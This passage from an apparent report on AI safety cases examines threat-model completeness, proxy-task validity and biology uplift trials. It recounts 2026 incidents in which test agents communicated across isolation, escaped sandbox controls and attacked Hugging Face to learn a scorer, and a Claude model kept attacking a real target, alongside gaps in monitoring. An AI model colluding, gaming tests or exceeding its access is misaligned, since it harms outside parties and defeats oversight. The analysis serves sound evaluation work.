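System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to such cases. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could lead to a loss if it is missing when needed or taken at the wrong time. For the testing environment, they might ask what happens if nobody stops a run that has gone wrong. But the questions come from the diagram, so if the analysts don't realise that the models can communicate, the diagram will have no line between the models and nothing will prompt the analysts to ask about that communication.

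Goemans and colleagues say both methods could support the claim that a developer has identified the major areas of risk, but they don't work through either one.

A developer can also ask a second team to draw up its own list of threats without seeing the first. Comparing the lists shows which threats only one team found, and the amount of overlap gives a rough idea of how many both teams missed.

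### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose one team lists 20 threats, another lists 15, and 10 threats appear on both lists. Together they have found 25. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 threats, or two-thirds. If the second list is a fair sample of all the threats, the first team found about two-thirds of the total. Its 20 threats would be two-thirds of about 30, which leaves about 5 that neither team found.

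In general, if the teams list *a* and *b* threats and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared threats. With 8 instead of 10, the total would be 37.5 and about 10 would be missing. With 12, the total would be 25 and 2 would be missing.

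A more serious problem is that the method assumes a threat on one list is no more likely than any other threat to be on the second list. If both teams picture a human attacker, they will find and miss many of the same threats, and the large overlap will make their lists look nearly complete. This can happen even if the teams never speak, because some threats are more obvious than others.

Suppose that 60 threats exist, of which 20 are obvious and 40 are obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, the results would be:

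| Kind of threat | Number that exist | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Obscure | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All | 60 | 22 | 16.6 |

The formula gives 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29 threats. The teams have found about 27 between them, so they would think they had missed about 2, when they have actually missed about 33.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams have different specialities. A team of biologists and a team of security researchers, for example, might share almost nothing. But two teams that know the same literature and have similar training are more likely to get an estimate that is too low, so a developer should treat it as a minimum.

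For AI threat models, the teams would also have to agree on what counts as one threat. Two published lists show the difficulty. Balesni and colleagues describe seven scenarios involving scheming, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has eight categories of dangerous capability. Three scenarios match a category fairly clearly: cheating on evaluations, undermining controls, and chemical or biological attack. With three matches, the formula gives a total of about 19 threats, of which 7 are on neither list. A looser reading could also match sabotage of military systems with OpenAI's cybersecurity category, and tampering with a successor model with its self-improvement category. With five matches, the total falls to about 11, of which 1 is on neither list.

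Neither figure is a sound estimate, because Balesni and colleagues offer their list as a set of examples and OpenAI selected its categories for a different purpose. To use the method properly, a developer would need teams working independently on the same question, at the same level of detail, and someone else to match their lists. Goemans and colleagues don't ask for such an estimate.

### Harm during testing

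Comparing a threat model with real incidents avoids having to judge it by another list of threats. The incidents of 2026 are a useful check because the harm occurred during the tests that developers ran to find out whether their models were dangerous.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. The agents, copies of the models working with software tools, were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat.

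METR concluded that the agents attacked an outside company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. On either account, the agents attacked the company in order to pass a test. A threat model that listed only criminals, terrorists and hostile states would have omitted them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Three organisations were affected, including a company that the model involved hadn't known existed. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. The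 models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise, although one carried on after recognising that its target was real.

The Claude models used only basic techniques in their accidental attacks on real companies. Testing whether they could find unknown software flaws would have been a poor measure of this danger, because a model could fail that test and still carry out such attacks. Testing the easiest threats first would have been more informative, but only if the testers had thought to include accidental attacks.

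OpenAI's threat models covered part of what happened. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 warns that a model with strong hacking ability might, if it could also act for long periods without direction, get past the barriers around it and the systems that monitor it. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. But the harm named in the warning is that OpenAI would lose the ability to track and reduce other risks, and damage to another organisation isn't mentioned. The framework is also concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI had misjudged a route by which a model could escape its control, but the harm was far too small to show that OpenAI had overlooked a catastrophe.

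The designers of the test environment had also considered unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's technical report says that they based the controls on the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". They hadn't expected the agents to cooperate, exploit unknown flaws in supporting software and find indirect ways out. OpenAI's monitoring had a related gap, as it didn't cover every run in which a model had tools. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it concentrated on the use of advanced models within the company and on major training runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest activities.

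OpenAI had evidence that could have corrected this picture. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around the end of that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were communicating, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Analysts using STPA look for missing control actions of this kind. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the messages.

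Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. One possible explanation is that the staff had no threat model in which cooperation between agents mattered, so they treated the cooperation as a fault to repair, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish this.

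Anthropic says that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios may appear to carry little risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats. This suggests that it had underestimated these threats in practice, whatever its formal policies covered.

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues had already written that a scheming model could cause unacceptable harm before its public release, including during evaluation, and that a comprehensive safety case would have to cover that period. Goemans and colleagues' template addresses the decision to deploy a model, so a developer could have completed all of it without considering harm during testing.

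These conclusions depend heavily on what the companies have chosen to report. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. It didn't verify OpenAI's report, nor did it examine the incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents and assess whether a developer's remedies would address them, work that could take weeks or months.

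An incident can also reveal a gap only after someone notices it. Anthropic's earliest cases went undetected from April until late July, and the two affected organisations that it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models with the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Both companies say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked much of this behaviour, so the delays are stronger evidence about monitoring during tests than about monitoring after release.

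A threat model needs enough detail to change a test or a safeguard in advance. In hindsight, a heading as broad as "cyberattack by an AI model" would cover everything that happened, but it wouldn't have told anyone what to do. OpenAI's warning about models escaping their test environments was specific enough to justify monitoring every run in which a capable model had tools, but OpenAI didn't require this for training and evaluations until after the attack. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something suspicious. That would be fast enough to interrupt a three-day attack if the system recognised it as an attack.

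## Proxy tasks: what makes a substitute test valid

Even if evaluators have listed every threat, a model's failure on proxy tasks can show that it is safe only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart put it in *Declare and Justify*.

### Necessity and correlation

Suppose the dangerous task is taking over a company's network. An attacker almost certainly has to operate a command line, so a system that can't operate one almost certainly can't take over the network. Writing attack code isn't necessary, because an attacker may get in with a password that an employee reveals, as in the earlier example.

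Testers often have evidence only that proxy scores correlate with performance on the real task, which is weaker than evidence that the ability the proxy tests is necessary for that task. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 40 systems can take over the network and that testers know which ones. They give all 40 an attack-code test and a command-line test.

| | Attack-code test | Command-line test |
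|---|---|---|
| Capable systems that pass | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other systems that pass | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Correct results | 90% | 62.5% |
| Dangerous systems among those that fail | 3 of 32 | 0 of 15 |

The attack-code test classifies 36 of the 40 systems correctly, but it misses 30% of the capable ones. Three of the 32 systems that fail it are dangerous, and a developer who treated failure as proof of inability would release all three. The command-line test makes far more errors, but they are all false alarms. This makes it the better test for an inability argument, although it leaves 25 systems that need further examination.

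The attack-code test looks accurate partly because most of the systems are harmless. Testers who declared all 40 safe would be right 75% of the time. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about an algorithm for detecting a rare disease, whose overall accuracy can be high even if it fails to find the few people who are ill.

It is hard to show from data that every system with the dangerous capability will pass the proxy test. Even if the test missed 26% of capable systems, there would be about a 5% chance that ten in a row would all pass. To be equally confident that the miss rate was below 5%, testers would need to see 59 capable systems all pass. They would also have to know that those systems were capable, which they can't safely find out.

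The alternative is to reason from the structure of the attack. In cases of misuse, this reasoning has to include the attacker, because the model may not have to do every necessary step. The attacker can do some of them or pay someone else to. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an attacker could combine two models, one good at generating ideas and the other at working out the details. The two together might pass a test that each would fail alone.

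### Four kinds of evidence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence of it, and a proxy can have strong evidence of one kind and weak evidence of another.

Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the relevant parts of the ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends matching tasks to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the results together bear on the whole pathway. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a similar approach. Specialists identified laboratory workflows for dangerous biological agents and mapped them to proxy agents, which have similar properties but less potential for harm. Meta then tested models with 300 multiple-choice questions. Such questions can't test the manual skill of carrying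 out the workflows, even if they cover the right ones. If the proxy is harder to grow than the dangerous agent, failure with it is also weak evidence of safety.

Tests have convergent validity if different ways of measuring the same ability agree. If a written virology exam and a practical troubleshooting exercise rank models in the same order, testers have more reason to trust both, though agreement is weaker evidence if the tests share a flaw. Disagreement can show that a convenient measure is a poor substitute. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a benchmark called SPIKE-Bench, on which models' refusals were a poor guide to the functional-risk scores of the protein sequences they generated.

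A proxy task has predictive validity if its scores predict outcomes beyond the test, such as when a model's score on written questions predicts how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that written and computer-based tasks may not predict success at a complete laboratory procedure. Trials with novices can check this directly.

A test has ecological validity if its conditions resemble those in which the harm would occur. A hacker can search the web, run specialised software and spend weeks on a target. A test that makes the model answer from memory in a single attempt will probably understate the danger, which is one reason *ABC-Bench* recommends testing models as agents with tools. But unrealistic conditions don't always undermine a low score. If a model can't get through an undefended simulated network, it will probably do no better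 against a similar network with defenders.

Some well-known benchmark flaws also matter less for an inability argument because they mostly inflate scores, and so cause more false alarms than false negatives. A model may have seen the questions during training, or it may pass by using a shortcut. Some tests on genetic sequences, for example, can be solved from simple features such as sequence length.

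*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a good benchmark should distinguish a system that has the mechanism behind an ability from one that gets the same results in another way. The paper applies this standard to a proposal for AI systems that learn autonomously, not to dangerous capabilities. Using it to support a safety claim could be counterproductive. A model that breaks into a network by imitating patterns in its training data is dangerous even if it lacks real understanding, and giving it a low score for that lack would make it look safe.

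### Three designs and what each assumes

The sequence of assessments that the Frontier Model Forum outlines uses three designs.

A relative capability assessment compares a model with an earlier one already judged safe. The comparison depends on benchmark scores tracking dangerous ability and on the earlier judgement being correct. The Frontier Model Forum notes that two models can perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, risky area. A model that has gained a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may also need separate tests even if its benchmark scores are lower than the earlier model's.

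When a new model is compared with an earlier one, an inflated score for the earlier model can produce false reassurance. If the earlier model had seen the questions during training and the new one hadn't, the new model would look weaker than it is. Many benchmarks also no longer separate the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a developer can't tell whether a slightly lower score reflects a weaker model.

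Comparing a model's score with those of open models can be evidence that releasing it would add little to what people could already obtain, but it isn't evidence that the model is incapable of helping with dangerous work. For example, on a test of practical molecular biology, Meta's Code World Model scored no higher than open models of similar ability, but about as high as the median human expert.

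A bottleneck assessment assumes that if the model can't remove a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, the attack is still blocked. This is the necessity condition applied to one step, and it fails if experts have chosen the wrong step. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, experts agree that coming up with a new biological threat is a bottleneck, but a model that fails at this could still help someone produce a known threat.

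Testers who run a threat simulation assessment, such as an uplift trial that covers a large part of an attack, don't have to know which step is the bottleneck. However, they have to assume that the simulation is close enough to the real attack and has enough participants to detect an effect. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution about negative results, because a slightly different scenario or more participants might have revealed a danger.

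Simulation organisers usually supply the goal, the laboratory and the materials, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face and makes everyone in the trial more successful than they would be without this help. The help can also hide some of the model's contribution, because a trial that provides the materials can't show whether the model would have helped someone acquire them.

### Baselines and thresholds

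Developers often decide what counts as a low score by comparing the model with people, and a common threshold is the performance of a specialist with a PhD. If a novice using the model does much worse than the specialist, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption may be wrong for an attacker who can keep trying, because someone with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

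The apprentice-level threshold in the template by Goemans and colleagues depends on which apprentices the testers recruit, how much time those apprentices get and what tools they may use. An unusually strong group would raise the threshold and make it easier for a model to stay below it.

The way testers combine people's scores can have the same effect. In Meta's molecular biology test, the human baseline came from biologists who each answered questions in their own area. Suppose a test covers three areas, and each expert scores 60% in their own area and 30% in the others. If they answer only questions in their own area, the baseline is 60%, but each would score 40% on the whole test. A model that scored 50% in every area would fall below the baseline while doing better overall than any expert.

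Uplift trials need participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model. Suppose the attackers are novices, and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 35%. If the organisers recruited biology students, whose rate rises from 30% to 40%, the trial would show an uplift of 10 percentage points instead of 25.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Otherwise, testers could miss that the model does better alone than with the participants. If it does, the participants may be limiting its performance, and a more practised attacker could get better results from it.

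Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. Only five of nine published evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list report how many people or teams took part. One of those five, by Anthropic, had eight people in each condition. If two of eight people in a comparison group succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 3% to 65%.

Developers who want to release a model also have an incentive to choose hard proxy tasks. Suppose a real attack has five steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one. The model would complete the whole attack about 59% of the time. If the developer chose a proxy with 12 steps of the same difficulty, the model would complete it only about 28% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the developer could declare the model safe even though it would succeed at the real attack more than half the time.

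A human baseline on the same tasks offers some protection, because people also do worse on longer tasks. It offers less protection if the developer chooses tasks that are harder for models than for people, such as reading a poor photograph of laboratory equipment. Developers can also write down their tasks and scoring rules before they see any results. The Frontier Model Forum supports this in some cases, but points out that testers often find flaws in an evaluation only once it is under way. A developer could allow for this by reporting results both before and after any correction.

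### Measuring how similar two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how closely a proxy resembles its target. In their example, experts would rate each task on 18 features, including the expertise it needs, its reliance on biology or programming, the tools involved, and how reversible its effects are. If *pₖ* and *tₖ* are the ratings of the proxy and the target on feature *k*, and *wₖ* is the weight of that feature, the similarity is

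*S* = Σ*wₖpₖtₖ* / (Σ*wₖpₖ* × Σ*wₖtₖ*).

A second formula converts similarity into a probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid | *S*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁*S*)).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two biological tasks. The proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is to plan how to acquire materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. They give the pair a similarity score of 0.78, which they convert to an 88% probability that the proxy is valid.

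The ratings are hypothetical, and the parameters, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, are assumed for illustration. With those parameters, a proxy with a similarity of 0 would still have a 68% probability of being valid, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% probability. The similarity formula needs correcting before anyone uses it, because doubling every weight halves the result even though the relative importance of the features hasn't changed.

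A better formula would still leave a conceptual problem, because similarity is symmetrical and so can't show which of two tasks is necessary for the other. For example, a model must be able to operate a command line to take over a network, but being able to operate one doesn't mean it can take over a network.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want evidence that the proxy predicts performance on other tasks. They suggest an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, which means predictions from the proxy account for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. At 0.25, the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than if testers ignored the proxy and always guessed the average. The appendix gives a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.06 and an error about 3% smaller.

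Neither bar is suitable for a safety claim. Across the 40 invented systems, the attack-code test has an *R*² of 0.52, above the bar of 0.25, but 30% of the capable systems fail it. The command-line test has an *R*² of only 0.20, but none of the capable systems fail it. These figures describe the original systems, not new ones, but they show that a developer using the bar of 0.25 could reject the safer test and keep the more dangerous one. A limit on the share of capable systems that fail the test would support an inability argument better.

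Such a limit would fit Vaccaro and colleagues' view that a false negative is worse than a false alarm. They recommend that uplift studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. A study could meet that standard and still mislead if its proxy missed 30% of capable systems.

To validate the index fully, researchers would have to measure uplift on the dangerous tasks themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with safe tasks that resemble one another and extending the findings from there. Their paper contains no such validation, so using the index for dangerous capabilities remains a proposal.

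### Models of the ability behind the score

Researchers can also use statistical models to examine what tests measure. In these models, ability is a hidden, or latent, variable that researchers infer from the pattern of scores across many tests.

Larger AI models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on a chemistry exam and a hacking test will correlate even if the two have little else in common. If a developer relied on this correlation to use the exam as a proxy for hacking ability, a small model trained specifically for hacking could fail the exam and still be able to carry out an attack.

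*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to separate an AI system's ability from its size. Factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities, leave size out, so the main "ability" they find in AI systems may just be size. Scaling-law models predict performance from size or from a summary of other scores, but they ignore measurement error. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, which also contain error.

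Kearns fitted the model to scores on ordinary reasoning tasks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. The model fitted the data better than the factor models did on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the scaling-law model. To apply the method to dangerous capabilities, researchers would need results from many AI systems on the same dangerous-capability tests. Even then, they couldn't detect an ability that none of the tests drew on.

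Jo and Wilson argue in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper that every score depends on a theory of capability, whether or not the testers state it. Reporting an average treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, which many exam boards use, gives more credit for success on harder questions. Other statistical models divide ability into skills and specify which skills each question needs.

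In these skill models, an AND rule means that a system needs every listed skill, and an OR rule means that any one is enough. A system with the necessary skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. A system without them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. The meaning of a low score on a set of proxy tasks also depends on whether the rule is AND or OR. Suppose that five tasks represent parts of an attack and that success on each is independent of the others.

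| Scores on the five tasks | Average | Chance of success if the attack needs all five | Chance of success if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on each | 60% | 8% | 99% |
| 100% on three, 0% on two | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 100% on one, 0% on four | 20% | 0% | 100% |

If the tasks are successive steps, reliable failure on one of them is enough to rule out the attack, but if they are alternative routes, the model has to fail all of them reliably. The model in the last row averages only 20%, yet it is certain to succeed if one route is enough.

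A capable model can also fail a test because of a slip. If it slips on 20% of attempts, a single attempt has a 20% chance of missing the capability, while three independent attempts have less than a 1% chance of all missing it. But Jo and Wilson present evidence that AI systems' errors often aren't independent. A particular wording may cause the same failure every time, so testers need to vary the question as well as repeat it.

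Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. Average scores and item response theory gave generally similar rankings of the models. But the estimates of social reasoning changed markedly depending on which of two skill models they used. In one, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor results on a film recommendation task. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, and many of the same errors were attributed to a lack of it.

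Testers could make a similar mistake with a dangerous capability. If a model fails a long chemistry task because it plans badly, they might conclude that it is weak at chemistry. An attacker who could do the planning would get more help from the model than the testers expected.

Jo and Wilson haven't tried their approach on dangerous capabilities. They propose an Evaluation Card where testers would record what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to one another, which sources of variation they considered, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the entry on how the tasks relate would matter most, because the developer would have to state whether they are steps or alternative routes before anyone interpreted a failure.

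## Biology: written tests compared with laboratory trials

Developers' best models now outscore experts on many written biology tests, so developers can no longer use low scores on these tests to argue that the models are harmless. A developer that still wants to argue that its models are not capable enough to be dangerous has to show that their skill on written tests gives people little help in a laboratory. One large randomised trial has tested how much models from mid-2025 help novices with laboratory work.

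### What models can do on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it to test practical judgement. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%.

The experts' score is better than it looks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), respondents had to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing would get a question with four statements right one time in 16. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they couldn't ask colleagues. It is impressive that the models beat experts working alone under a time limit, but this doesn't show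 that they would beat a working laboratory.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap with questions it had kept private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its experts scored 38% on more than 280 open-ended biology questions and that the best models scored about 60% higher, which would be roughly 61%. On the biology troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44% and the best models almost 90% higher, or about 83%. The experts had PhDs or experience that AISI considered equivalent, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, so some may have done little recent laboratory work. AI models graded the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working on checking such graders.

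AISI also asked models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Models began producing feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. In AISI's study of non-experts writing protocols for recovering a virus, the odds ratio was 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the benefit of using a model is unlikely to be due to chance. But models still struggled to design plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) from start to finish. For example, they put the pieces in the wrong order.

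Models hadn't fully overcome this weakness by October 2026. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning the assembly of DNA, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 27.0% on tasks that required a complete laboratory plan. It never solved 14 of the 50 tasks, despite ten attempts at each. Its failed plans usually read well, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required would have spotted the mistakes. Some plans failed because their documentation was incomplete, not because the biology was wrong, so the pass rate may understate how useful the plans would be to an expert. A novice would have more trouble telling the good plans from the bad.

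### People using models on paper

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the information models provide. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks either with models or with only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

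The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from only 5% to 17%. The ratio of those percentages is at most 3.9, even allowing for rounding, so the 4.16 figure may be an odds ratio or an adjusted estimate. A rise of 12 percentage points is still a substantial benefit, but most answers were wrong even with a model's help.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, about half what the latest models score alone. This comparison overstates the gap because some of those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but the novices clearly didn't get the best results their models could produce.

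Developers also run planning trials, in which participants write a plan for obtaining or making a biological weapon and experts grade it. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in such trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, although trials of this kind had usually been small. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger trial, with 33 PhD biologists. Those with AI models averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

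### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer.

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology. They all had four hours of training in using AI models before the organisers randomly assigned 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet group.

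The internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked AI tools and messaging services. The model group had the same resources, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

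After a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants worked on three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling DNA into plasmids, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. In a fifth task, participants measured genetic material.

The organisers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

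Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had registered this outcome in advance as the main one, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

The model group did better on some other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is weaker because excluding dropouts can undo the balance that randomisation created.

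Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last one of the DNA task, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the comparison group. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and make progress, but not finish them.

### What the result excludes

The main comparison is based on nine successes. If three more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79.

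The organisers had assumed that far more people would succeed, about 14 (18.8%) in the internet group and 31 (40.4%) in the model group. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They chose this analysis after the trial, so its result deserves less weight than the result of a planned analysis.

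| Outcome | Success with models relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the combined analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, from the combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The claim that models gave about 1.4 times uplift comes from the last row. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio for a typical task lies between 0.74 and 2.62. This interval includes 1, so the models may have made no difference, but they may also have reduced success by about a quarter or doubled it. Under the same assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least a little, and an average uplift of more than 2.62 times is unlikely.

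This upper limit applies to one task and to the average novice. If a model tripled the chance of success for one novice in 20 and did nothing for the rest, the average ratio would be only 1.1. Small effects can also multiply over a long process. If a model raised the chance of success at each of four steps by a factor of 1.42, the chance of completing all four would be about four times as high.

Vaccaro and colleagues say researchers shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. They suggest a fivefold uplift as one threshold. Hong and colleagues didn't run such a test, but the upper limit of their interval for uplift on the core tasks is 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift but not against a twofold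 one.

Whether that is reassuring depends on how much harm a smaller uplift could do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. These estimates are only judgements, but they suggest that concern should start before uplift reaches fivefold.

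### Why the trial and the written tests disagree

The result surprised most respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues. Before seeing it, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, with medians of 30% and 40%.

One explanation is that written tests overstate how much models help novices. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Over time, participants in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would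 have helped them.

The trial may also have understated what the models could do, because many participants used them poorly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. If poor use were the main problem, the heaviest users should have done best, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in the cell task. That estimate was imprecise, and struggling participants may have turned to the models more often, which would hide a benefit. By contrast, AISI reports that in its own unpublished studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. It gives no figures and doesn't say how a comparison group did.

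More of the model group might have finished if the trial had lasted longer, since that group was further ahead at most steps. But the internet group could also have used the extra weeks to catch up.

The most informative evidence comes from the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis of the DNA task by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original study judged that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the right plasmids, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the laboratory work.

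But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the right materials.

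The models did well on questions about troubleshooting but gave bad advice on a design problem, and they had already done poorly at design in AISI's plasmid test. At least part of the gap between the written tests and the trial therefore came from relying on the wrong written tests, a problem a developer could have found without a laboratory.

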